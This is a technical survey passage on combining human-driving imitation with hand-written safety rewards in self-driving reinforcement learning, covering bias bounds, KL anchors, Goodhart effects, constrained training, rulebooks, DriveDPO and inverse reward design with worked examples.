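Other errors, even small ones, can change the ranking. Suppose a reward scores the left lane 0.01 points too high at every step. Without discounting, staying in that lane for 100 steps earns one undeserved point, as much as Cornelisse and colleagues deduct for a collision.

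### A bound on the lost return

Suppose that b is never larger than ε in either direction. The total bias over a drive is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy under R* and π̂ the best policy under R_safe. The true return lost by training on the wrong reward is

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = [J_safe(π*) − J_safe(π̂)] + [J_b(π̂) − J_b(π*)]

The first bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy under R_safe. The second is at most twice the largest total bias. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

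This bound is the tightest possible without knowing more about b. Suppose road A is truly worth just under 2ε more per step than road B, but the reward scores A too low by ε and B too high by ε. Road B then scores slightly higher, and a policy that takes it loses almost 2ε per step.

In practice, the bound usually allows a large loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, it equals 200ε, so an error of 0.05 per step allows a loss of 10 points, equivalent to ten collisions at one point each. With the discount factor of 0.92 that Lu and colleagues used, it equals 25ε.

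The bound also assumes the largest error at every step, even if that error occurs only in rare events. In the earlier calculation of acceptable crash rates, a completed trip earned 1 point and a crash had to lose about 83,000. A reward that deducts only 1 point for a crash has an error of 82,999. At γ = 0.99 the bound then allows a loss of 16.6 million points, although the worst possible trip is only 83,001 points below the best one. *Correlated Proxies* also objects that realistic rewards can differ from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so there may be no useful ε.

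### What an anchor adds

An anchored policy multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by exp(R_safe / β), so the bias contributes a factor of its own:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(R*(a) / β) × exp(b(a) / β)

An error of 0.4 in the hand-written reward makes an action 1.5 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β = 0.2. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives an extra factor of this kind for language models and includes an example in which a reward that looks predictive during training makes the results worse.

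For a single choice, the anchor limits how much the expected bias can change:

|E_π[b] − E_τ[b]| ≤ ε Σ_a |π(a) − τ(a)| ≤ ε √(2 D_KL(π ‖ τ))

The first step holds because no action's bias exceeds ε. The second uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total difference in probabilities in terms of the KL divergence. That difference stays the same when π and τ are swapped, so the bound also holds with D_KL(τ ‖ π).

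The same inequality limits how much worse than its anchor the policy can be. Write D for D_KL(π ‖ τ). The best anchored policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the anchor itself, for which the penalty is zero, so its gain in R_safe is at least βD. Subtracting the largest possible change in bias gives

E_π[R*] − E_τ[R*] ≥ βD − ε√(2D) ≥ −ε² / (2β)

The last expression is the minimum over all values of D. With ε = 0.4, the policy can fall at most 0.08 below the anchor when β = 1 and 0.4 when β = 0.2. Doubling the anchor strength halves the worst possible loss, and halving the error cuts it to a quarter. The bound doesn't measure how good the anchor is.

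The guarantee is much weaker over a whole drive. If the drive is treated as a single choice, its total bias is at most ε/(1 − γ), and its divergence K is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The expected bias can then move by up to √(2K) × ε/(1 − γ). Keeping √(2K) at 0.2 requires K to be 0.02, an average of 0.0002 per step over 100 steps. The van example with β = 1 has a divergence of 0.018, so that one decision would account for nearly all of the 0.02.

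### The van with a cost for waiting

In the van example, R_safe gives waiting and passing wide the same score of zero. Suppose the correct score for waiting is −c, with c > 0, because waiting delays the passengers and the traffic behind. The bias is then c for waiting and zero for the other two options.

Anchoring keeps the human ratio of two wide passes to each wait, so whenever the penalty moves a probability x away from close passes, one third of it goes to waiting and two thirds to wide passes. The true reward changes by

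0.4x − (c/3)x = x(0.4 − c/3)

This is positive only if c is below 1.2, that is, if waiting once is less bad than three close passes. The anchor strength determines x but does not appear in the bracket, so it affects the size of the change but not its sign.

| True expected reward | c = 0.3 | c = 1.2 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| Anchored policy, β = 1 | −0.28 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
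| Anchored policy, β = 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Anchored policy, β close to 0 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.67 |

If c is 2, every value of β gives a worse result than copying people. The best an engineer can do by tuning β is to make the anchor so strong that the safety reward has no effect. Reversing the KL divergence or adding a cloning loss gives the same break-even point, because both also preserve the ratio of waits to wide passes.

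When the log-probability reward is added with a small weight λ, the best policy instead always passes wide, so the missing delay cost does no harm. But this result depends on how often people choose each action. If people waited 20% of the time and passed wide 10% of the time, the same method would teach the car to wait every time.

The easier way to fix a missing term is to add it, even with a rough value. Suppose the true delay penalty is 2 and the engineers set it to 1. With β = 0.2, the policy waits 0.2% of the time, passes close 32% of the time and passes wide 68% of the time. Its true expected reward is −0.13, compared with −0.60 without the term.

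### When errors have no limit

The bounds so far assume that the error is at most ε. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what an anchor can do when the error is unbounded. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their answer depends on how often extreme scores occur under the anchor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a policy scores above t with probability 1/t, which raises its average score by about one point or more. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the anchor scores above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

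| Score t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can gain an extra point of average reward with almost no divergence from the anchor by relying on ever rarer and more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, such a policy may actually be no better than the anchor.

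They also prove that weakening the anchor raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. They show why independence matters with an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but large errors occur only where the true value is middling. Selecting for the highest scores then picks middling outcomes.

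The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the anchor, but not that training will produce them. They cannot exist if the reward is bounded above and below, as driving rewards often are. The reward Lu and colleagues used lies between −3 and 0 at every step, so a policy cannot get extreme scores.

However, limiting a reward can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with a capped reward, which has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. The harm from crashes probably has a heavy tail too, since a few kill people and most cause only minor damage. A reward that cannot go below −3 per step penalizes a fatal crash about as much as a minor one, so b is largest in the worst crashes.

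### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on deliberately faulty rewards and scored the policies on the true ones. They built nine faulty rewards in four simulators, covering traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policy became more capable.

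In the traffic simulator, a policy controls a few cars among others that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The true reward favours short commutes and smooth driving. Each faulty version changes one thing about this reward.

| Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Yes |
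| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |

The third fault had the clearest effect. Cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp permanently. Stopping scores well because it can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the last one merges and they all drive at 27 m/s, the average is 27 m/s. If it stops on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 30 m/s, the average is 28.5 m/s.

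Pan and colleagues found sudden changes of this kind in four of the five cases where the true reward fell. When they gave the traffic policy finer control over its acceleration, its true reward also fell, while the faulty reward stayed about the same. These results show a further difficulty with designing rewards by trial and error, because a fault may appear only when the final network is larger than those used in the trials.

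A faulty reward can look sound when designers check it against data. In most of the cases tested, the faulty and true rewards had a clear positive correlation, even for policies that exploited the difference. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the faulty reward. *Correlated Proxies* reports a positive correlation for the same pair of rewards on data from ordinary driving. The two results are compatible because higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes until a policy learns to block the ramp.

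None of these policies had an anchor, but Pan and colleagues tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal the faulty ones. They measured distance by comparing the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. A detector that guessed at random would score 50%. For the merging task with average speed, the average distance scored 53 to 55%, depending on the distance measure, while the range of distances over a drive scored 71%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

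### Comparing actions or visited places

*Correlated Proxies* adds a reference policy to the same merging task. This policy is cloned from the Intelligent Driver Model, so it imitates a formula for human driving rather than real drivers. Training starts from the reference policy and rewards average speed, minus a penalty for departing from that policy.

The study compares two kinds of penalty. One measures the difference between the action probabilities in each state, as the anchored driving policies in the previous section do. The other measures the difference in occupancy. It tests each with the KL divergence and with the χ² divergence, which grows much faster when the policy does something the anchor rarely does:

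χ²(ρ_π ‖ ρ_τ) = E_π[ρ_π(s, a) / ρ_τ(s, a) − 1]

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Cloned policy without further training | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 |
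| Average speed, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

In this task, having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. Trained on the faulty reward without a penalty, the policy ended up 25 times worse than the clone it started from. With the same reward, training with the KL penalty on actions produced about 70% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave, and training with the χ² penalty on occupancy produced about 84%.

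The penalty also had to be strong enough. With the χ² penalty on actions, a strength of 0.0001 gave −1.29, but 0.00004 gave −50.84. Finding the best strength required knowing the true reward, which engineers do not have for real driving. Occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

Theory supports comparing occupancies more strongly than these traffic results do. Small changes in action probabilities can accumulate into a large change in where the car ends up. Suppose an anchor policy has a 0.1% chance per step of drifting onto the hard shoulder and staying there, and a trained policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only 0.014 per step, but after 100 steps the anchor has about a 10% chance of being on the shoulder and the trained policy has a 63% chance.

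*Correlated Proxies* proves that this weakness is general. For almost any penalty on the average difference in action probabilities, however steeply it rises, there is a task where a policy improves the penalised score but does worse than the anchor on the true reward. The action penalties also failed to improve on the anchor in two of the other simulators, glucose control and epidemic policy.

Comparing occupancies does give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the hand-written and true rewards over the anchor's driving. Measure each gain over the anchor in standard deviations of that reward under the anchor. Then

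true gain ≥ (1/r) × [hand-written gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Gains are measured in average reward per discounted step. With r = 0.8, a gain of 0.4 in the hand-written reward and a χ² of 0.25, the true gain is at least 0.125. If the same gain required a χ² of 0.5, the lower bound would be slightly negative and would not guarantee any true gain. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one needs no limit on the size of individual errors.

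χ² is finite only if the policy never does anything the anchor never does. If the policy makes a swerve that the anchor never makes, χ² is infinite, even if the swerve saves a life. The correlation r is also computed over the anchor's ordinary driving, where emergencies have almost no weight, so a reward can have a high r and still be badly wrong in an emergency.

In practice, neither policy's occupancy is available as a formula, so the study compares them with a discriminator, as GAIL does. With the KL version, applying the penalty means adding a weighted imitation reward, log D − log(1 − D), to the hand-written reward. A reward from a discriminator can thus limit the damage from a faulty hand-written reward in a way that a cloning loss or a penalty on actions cannot.

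### CRAFT: correcting a prediction with what happened

Another approach is to estimate the error and subtract it, as *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does for one kind of error in driving. Fine-tuning often scores several candidate paths by predicting how each would turn out, which gives feedback in every situation but depends on accurate predictions. Driving one path in the simulator gives the actual outcome, but collisions and other informative events are rare.

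From each state the policy reaches, CRAFT predicts two seconds of driving for every candidate path. In this prediction, nearby vehicles continue their current motion and then brake, regardless of what the car does. CRAFT scores the paths on efficiency, safety and compliance with traffic rules, and compares them with each other. The car then drives one path in the CARLA simulator, where collisions or traffic violations provide a correction.

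The value of a path in CARLA is the predicted value plus a remainder. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in the training gradient is at most proportional to the error in estimating that remainder, so a poor prediction does no lasting harm if the remainder is estimated accurately. Their estimate covers only the traffic events, so it is approximate.

Fine-tuning also keeps the policy close to a teacher by penalizing the KL divergence between them in both directions, with more weight on D_KL(π ‖ teacher). The teacher starts as the policy trained by imitation but is then updated as a moving average of the fine-tuned policy, so the penalty limits sudden changes more than it preserves human driving.

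The table gives the results for SparseDriveV2, a planner that chooses from a fixed set of paths, on the Bench2Drive benchmark.

| Training | Driving score | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.4 | 45.5% |
| With the teacher | 66.5 | 46.4% |
| With the teacher and predicted scores | 68.4 | 48.2% |
| With the correction as well | 71.1 | 50.5% |

The correction accounts for 2.7 of the 4.7 points gained. When Chen and colleagues repeated evaluations of other planners with different random seeds, the driving score varied by 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be evaluation noise. They did not repeat the training, whose results could vary more. With two other planners, CRAFT scored 2.3 and 0.5 points higher than fine-tuning on predicted scores alone, but the 0.5-point difference is within the noise.

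Fine-tuning on predicted scores alone also got worse at the largest amounts of data, while CRAFT kept improving. This fits the idea that with more training, the policy learns to exploit errors in the predicted scores. CRAFT improved overall scores, but performance fell in some types of scenario. For example, SparseDriveV2 completed 43.8% of merging scenarios before CRAFT and 40.0% afterwards.

CRAFT removes the difference between predicted and simulated outcomes, but it scores both with the same hand-written reward. If that reward has no term for the delay behind the van, the correction from driving the path in CARLA will not account for the delay either.

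### Does imitation make a simple reward sufficient?

Lu and colleagues argue that designers can avoid the hard problem of defining good driving by leaving most of it to imitation, so that "the simple reward function only needs to encode safety constraints". The anchored policies trained with rewards of +1 and −1 partly support this, since they learned a more human pace and larger gaps although the reward covered neither.

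The design of the reward still mattered when combined with imitation, even in the Waymo study. When Lu and colleagues replaced their graded penalties with a plain −1 for each failure, the policy failed more often. The policy did better when the collision and road-edge terms had similar weights, and when the penalties began a little before contact. The reward had no progress term, and imitation did not fully make up for its absence.

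Imitation fills omissions best where there are many recordings. With a cloning loss, the hand-written reward counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches a situation, and imitation counts in proportion to how often the recordings contain it. For a policy that can choose its probabilities separately in each situation, the effective imitation weight is

λ × (frequency in the recordings) / (frequency in the policy's driving)

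Suppose a situation makes up one in a million recorded steps but one in 10,000 training steps, because the engineers chose difficult scenes for training. The effective weight is then a hundredth of λ. In the van example, lowering the weight from 0.32 to 0.0032 reduces close passes from 40% to 0.6% and raises waiting from 20% to 33%. This is almost exactly what R_safe alone would produce, so any error in R_safe has nearly its full effect. Training on rare, dangerous scenes therefore makes the policy depend more on the hand-written reward in the scenes where people have provided the least guidance.

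An anchor policy does not fade in this way, but its probabilities in rare situations are only extrapolations. In those situations, a strong anchor replaces the reward's bias with its own mistakes.

A collision penalty is arguably most accurate when a crash is imminent. Avoiding the crash then matters far more than comfort, lane position or courtesy, so a reward that omits those terms will usually still rank the actions correctly. For example, if the true penalty is 100 points for a crash and 1 point for hard braking, ignoring the discomfort changes the advantage of braking to avoid the crash from 99 points to 100.

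The experiments fit this argument. On the hardest 1% of Waymo's scenes, the policy trained on the reward alone failed less often than the one trained by behavior cloning, although it failed more often on ordinary scenes. In Zhang and colleagues' staged emergencies, cars trained on the reward alone crashed far less often than cars trained by behavior cloning.

The reply is convincing when one option avoids the crash and the others do not, but it is weaker when every option has a penalty. Suppose a reward deducts 1 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road, and either event ends the drive. A car that can avoid a pedestrian only by driving onto the verge loses 1 point if it does so now. If it stays on the road and hits the pedestrian one second (ten steps) later, discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the penalty to 0.90, so hitting the pedestrian gives the higher return. Recordings of ordinary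 driving contain almost no examples that could correct this.

Many rare situations also involve no imminent crash. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the collision penalty does not help the policy choose an action, the red-light penalty discourages the correct one, and the recordings may contain only a few similar scenes.

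## Constraints, priorities and uncertainty in place of a fixed weight

An imitation weight or an anchor strength sets the same trade-off between safety and human-likeness in every situation. Engineers can instead constrain one signal and optimise the other, rank the signals in a strict order, or treat both rewards as uncertain evidence about the intended objective.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

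Constrained training optimises one signal subject to a limit on the other. For example, engineers can ask for the most human-like policy whose expected safety penalty is at most d:

maximise J_im(π) subject to J_safe(π) ≥ −d

The usual way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. This weight, μ, is a Lagrange multiplier:

J_im(π) + μ [J_safe(π) + d]

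Training alternates between improving the policy for the current μ and updating μ itself:

μ ← max(0, μ + η [−J_safe(π) − d])

Here η is a step size. While the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and μ rises, so safety gets more weight. Once the policy is within the limit, μ falls, though never below zero. μ corresponds to 1/λ, as does the penalty weight in RTR.

In the van example, a close pass has a penalty of 0.4, so a limit of d = 0.04 allows close passes at most 10% of the time. With the log-probability reward, the best policy within this limit passes close 10% of the time and wide 90% of the time, a mixture that no fixed weight singles out. The multiplier that supports this policy is 3.13, or 1/0.32, where 0.32 is the imitation weight at which close and wide passes tie.

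Training does not always settle on that mixture. Suppose η is 1 and the policy adapts fully after each update. While the policy always passes close, it exceeds the limit by 0.36, so μ rises by 0.36 per round. When μ goes above 3.13, the policy switches to always passing wide, which is 0.04 below the limit, so μ falls by 0.04 per round. Training then alternates between the two, with about one round of close passes for every nine rounds of wide ones. This gives the right mixture on average, but no single round produces a policy that mixes the two. Real policies change gradually and usually keep some randomness, which dampens these swings.

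With a limit, the scale of the imitation reward no longer matters. If engineers multiply R_im by ten, μ settles at ten times its previous value and the policy stays the same. The scale of R_safe still matters, because d is in the same units. Engineers still have to choose d, but a maximum collision rate is easier to interpret and defend than a value of λ.

A limit on an average can hide large differences between situations. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 scenes and 1% of scenes are difficult. A policy that never collides in the easy scenes and collides in 10% of the difficult ones meets the limit exactly.

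The constraint also enforces any errors in R_safe. If the van is empty and passing close is reasonable, the limit of 0.04 still cuts close passes from 70% to 10%. A strong enough human preference can outweigh a small error in the safety reward under a fixed weight, but not under a constraint, because μ keeps rising until the policy meets the limit. The constraint doesn't correct an omission in R_safe either, since a policy that waits behind the van indefinitely is well within the limit.

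### CIMRL: a risk limit on every decision

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a constrained system built at the self-driving company Nuro. A model trained on human driving proposes a set of paths, and a policy learns which one to take through reinforcement learning. One critic estimates each path's future task reward, such as progress along the route, and another estimates its future risk. A task policy chooses among the paths whose estimated risk is below a set limit. If there are none, a recovery policy tries to minimise risk until an acceptable path becomes available.

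Because the limit applies to each decision, safe driving in easy scenes cannot compensate for risk in difficult ones. A sharp limit can make the car's behaviour change abruptly, so CIMRL also divides a path's task value by a factor that grows with its estimated risk.

The list of proposed paths works like an extreme form of anchor. It excludes every other path, including any emergency swerve that the imitation model fails to propose, and does not favor any listed path over another. Booher and colleagues therefore also tested a version that adds paths from a rule-based planner.

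They first tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded scenes.

| Method | Distance from the recorded path | Collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model's most likely path | 29.9 m | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on direct controls | 0.6 m | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| CIMRL | 1.6 m | 16.8% | 21.7% |

CIMRL had the fewest collisions, but it left the road more often than the imitation model. It also strayed further from the human path than reinforcement learning without proposed paths, so these results do not show that choosing from human-like paths makes the driving more human-like. All the failure rates are high. Booher and colleagues explain that small heading errors build up and rotate the proposed paths until they lead off the road, and then no policy can easily recover. A risk limit helps little in that situation if all the proposed paths exceed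 it.

Their second test used 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data. The results appear to be on a relative scale, with the cloned policy at 100 for both collisions and getting stuck. CIMRL reduced collisions to 82 and getting stuck to 55. Adding the rule-based paths reduced getting stuck further, to 17, but collisions rose to 88. Booher and colleagues say a larger set of paths is harder to explore. The other road users did not react, so some of the collisions were probably false alarms. Nuro also ran CIMRL-trained policies on public roads, but the published figures all come from simulation.

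### Task performance first, imitation second

A robotics study from ETH Zurich uses a constraint to decide how much a robot should learn from flawed demonstrations. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, train a policy to

maximise J_im(π) subject to J_task(π) ≥ α J_best

where J_best is the best average task score seen in training and α is a fraction such as 0.9. Training starts with the task reward alone, which provides a first value for J_best. After that, J_best can only rise. This avoids a limit that no policy can reach, which could easily happen if engineers had to guess the best possible score.

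To keep training stable, Wen and colleagues convert the multiplier into a weight between 0 and 1 and use it to average the two signals, which they first put on a common scale. Averaging this way no longer guarantees an exact solution.

ConsMimic was tested on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The humanoid's demonstrations came from flat ground, but two of its tasks involved stairs and stepping stones. A policy with a fixed imitation weight of 0.5 imitated the demonstrations well but failed at those two tasks. ConsMimic scored close to a policy trained on the task alone, and it imitated better than every other method that could do the tasks.

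The arm's demonstrations followed a wavy path to a target that the arm could have reached directly. At α = 1 the arm did not imitate the demonstrations, at 0.9 it adopted some of their style, and at 0.8 it followed them fully while still meeting the limit. On the real four-legged robot, ConsMimic reduced mechanical work from 1,337 to 1,143 joules per run, but the standard deviations were about 500 joules, so the saving is uncertain.

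This method is attractive for driving because imitation selects among all the policies that meet the limit on task reward. But a biased task reward can still exclude the right policy. In the merging example from the earlier section on bias, a policy that parks a car on the ramp averages 28.5 m/s and one that merges averages 27 m/s. If training finds the parking policy, α = 0.95 sets the limit at 27.1 m/s and rules out merging, even if every human driver merges. With α = 0.9, the limit is 25.7 m/s, and imitation can select the merging policy. A lower α therefore lets imitation correct larger errors in the task reward.

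The formula also assumes that scores are positive. With a reward made only of penalties, such as the one in Waymo's BC-SAC, the best score might be −10. Ninety per cent of that is −9, which is higher than any policy can score. Engineers would have to define the limit as an allowed drop from the best score instead.

Wen and colleagues note that their method does not separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones. A bad habit that lowers the task reward only slightly will pass the test as easily as a good convention.

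### Rulebooks: strict priorities

A strict ordering of rules needs no exchange rate between them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a system in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they used it in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Their ordering guides a planner that compares possible paths, but it could also define the objective of a learned policy.

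Each rule r assigns every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. A speed rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule can measure the energy transferred to human bodies. If the car has to break a rule, minimizing r(x) keeps the violation as small as possible.

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does. If the rules form a single ranking, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, or give them equal rank and add their violations with weights.

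In one experiment that closely resembles the van example, a stationary vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the top rule was to avoid remaining stuck behind it. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, nuTonomy's planner crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When lane keeping ranked higher, the planner stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

Censi and colleagues allow rules learned from human driving but rank them below safety, so faulty or even deliberately corrupted demonstrations cannot override a safety rule. The company's production system had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

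A strict ranking also prevents learned rules from correcting a mistake in a rule above them. Suppose a rule requiring one metre of clearance ranks above lane keeping. A sensor error makes a path with exactly one metre of clearance look 1 cm too close, while another path meets the requirement by going well into the opposite lane. If no higher rule favours either path, the planner takes the second, because avoiding the apparent 1 cm violation takes priority over any amount of driving in the wrong lane. In a weighted sum, the same error would change the score only slightly.

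The problem is worse for a top rule that rarely produces ties. If that rule measured the estimated probability of injuring someone, almost every path would have a slightly different value. The planner would always pick the path with the lowest probability, and the rules for traffic law, comfort and progress would hardly ever affect its choice. Many of the rules that Censi and colleagues describe are exactly zero for ordinary driving, so lower rules can decide between paths that tie. Engineers can also round small violations down to zero, but they have to choose a tolerance, which is another kind of limit.

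The order of the top rules can also have uncomfortable results. In another experiment, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more distance to brake. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact with a vehicle driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should come from public debate and regulation, not from engineers alone.

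### DriveDPO: learning from unsafe paths that look human

DriveDPO, the method of Shang and colleagues, uses unsafe paths that lie close to the human one as training examples.

The policy chooses from 8,192 candidate paths, which come from grouping similar recorded human paths. In the first stage of training, the target probability of each path is proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^0.1 × (PDM score)

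If NAVSIM gives a path a PDM score of zero, the path gets zero probability, however similar it is to the human path. Among the other paths, similarity has a small influence because it is raised to the power 0.1. Similarity shrinks by a factor of e for each unit of distance from the human path, so a path that scores 0.5 has to be 5.9 units closer than one that scores 0.9 to be equally likely.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training that learns from pairs of outputs. In each scene, the policy samples 1,024 paths. The preferred path, a_w, is the one with the highest target probability. The rejected path, a_l, is the one closest to the human path among those with a PDM score below 0.3. Training then minimises

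−log σ(β [log(π(a_w) / π_ref(a_w)) − log(π(a_l) / π_ref(a_l))])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π_ref is a frozen reference policy. The formula follows from the solution for an anchored policy, in which an action's reward equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two actions, so the expression inside σ is the difference in reward implied by the policy's probabilities. Training increases that difference in favour of the preferred path.

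A simpler version rejects the path with the lowest target probability, but a competent policy is already unlikely to choose such a path. An unsafe path close to the human one is more informative because it shows where driving stops being acceptable. The table gives total NAVSIM scores out of 100.

| Training | Total |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the human path only | 82.5 |
| PDM score only | 87.2 |
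| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the lowest-ranked path | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the unsafe path nearest the preferred one | 89.7 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the unsafe path nearest the human one | 90.0 |

Combining the signals made the largest difference. DPO added 1.2 points, of which 0.7 came from choosing more informative rejected paths.

Imitation also improved the collision subscore, from 95.3 with the PDM score alone to 97.9 with both signals, although the PDM score already penalises collisions. Shang and colleagues say that the policy trained on rules alone drove aggressively. The form of the target probably contributes too, because without the similarity term, a path that scores 0.9 is only 10% less likely than a perfect one. The target is therefore spread over many candidates and gives the policy little guidance. The human path is a reliable choice among them,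 especially since NAVSIM keeps only scenes in which the human drove well by NAVSIM's rules.

Because of that selection, the results give little evidence of how DriveDPO would handle justified rule-breaking. If a driver broke a rule for a good reason and scored zero, the method could reject the path the driver took.

On Bench2Drive, where the car drives through a full simulation, DriveDPO scored 62.0, compared with 59.9 for the best of four other planners in the study. Its comfort score was 26.8, well below the 46.0 of one of those planners. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the PDM score, a fixed formula, cannot capture every risk.

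### Inverse reward design

Methods based on constraints, priorities or preference pairs all assume that the hand-written reward is correct. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead treat it as evidence of what its designers want. They assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it may be wrong in others.

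Let M be the scenes that the designers considered, π_safe the policy that R_safe produces there, and J*_M(π_safe) the true return of that policy in those scenes. The likelihood of the designers choosing R_safe is

P(R_safe | R*, M) ∝ exp(k J*_M(π_safe))

The number k measures how good the designers are at their job. At k = 0 they choose at random, and a large k means that they nearly always find one of the best available rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate objective:

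P(R* | R_safe, M) ∝ P(R_safe | R*, M) P(R*)

The van example shows why M matters. Suppose the designers left out a penalty for waiting, and the true penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If they tested the reward only on clear roads, a waiting penalty would have made no difference to the driving. Leaving it out is therefore no evidence about its true value, and 0 and 2 remain equally likely. At a double-parked van, the average penalty for waiting is 1, so passing wide is better.

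Now suppose that the designers tested the reward at the van, saw the car wait a third of the time, and kept the reward anyway. If the true penalty were 2, this policy would have a true return of −0.67, compared with 0 for a policy that always passes wide. With k = 5 and only these two policies to choose from, the designers would keep the reward with a probability of 3%, compared with 50% if waiting were harmless. Their decision to keep it therefore raises the probability that waiting is harmless from 50% to 94%. The same formula for R_safe can support different conclusions about the true penalty, depending on where its designers tested it.

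Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target over dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not cover. A robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot's estimate of the lava's value stays uncertain because lava never appeared in the designer's scenes, and a robot that plans cautiously avoids it. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor features and no label for lava.

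Caution has to be defined, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do it, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of the whole path, or comparing rewards with those of a reference behaviour. Comparing with a reference removes the effect of adding a constant to a candidate reward, which changes its worst case but not the behaviour it recommends. A reference that is always safe is hard to find in driving, since stopping can be the wrong choice on a motorway.

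The calculation takes a lot of computation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method has to know which rewards the designers could have chosen and how the car would behave under each. To turn the likelihood into a probability, it must compare R_safe with all those alternatives, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this by sampling some of the alternatives. In a second approximation, they simulate the behaviour that R_safe produces in the designers' scenes and apply inverse reinforcement learning to it as if it were k human demonstrations, which makes hand-written rewards the same kind of evidence as recordings.

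### When two confident sources disagree

The obvious way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. This is correct if the sources are independent and the model of each source is accurate. If one model is wrong, the product can strongly favor a wrong conclusion.

Suppose we want to know which of three actions is best at the van. Before seeing either signal, we consider each action equally likely to be best. The two signals give these likelihoods.

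| Best action | Safety reward | Human driving | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5% | 5% | 57% |
| Pass close | 0.1% | 94.9% | 22% |
| Pass wide | 94.9% | 0.1% | 22% |

Each source assigns waiting a low likelihood, but the combined result favours it because each assigns a likelihood close to zero to the other's most likely option. The calculation is correct if both likelihoods are. However, a disagreement this strong is better explained by a fault in one of the models, and multiplying the likelihoods does not account for that possibility.

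Multiplying normal distributions causes a similar problem. If one source puts a reward weight at 0 and another puts it at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the product is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The combined estimate is more certain than either original estimate, even though the two sources contradict each other.

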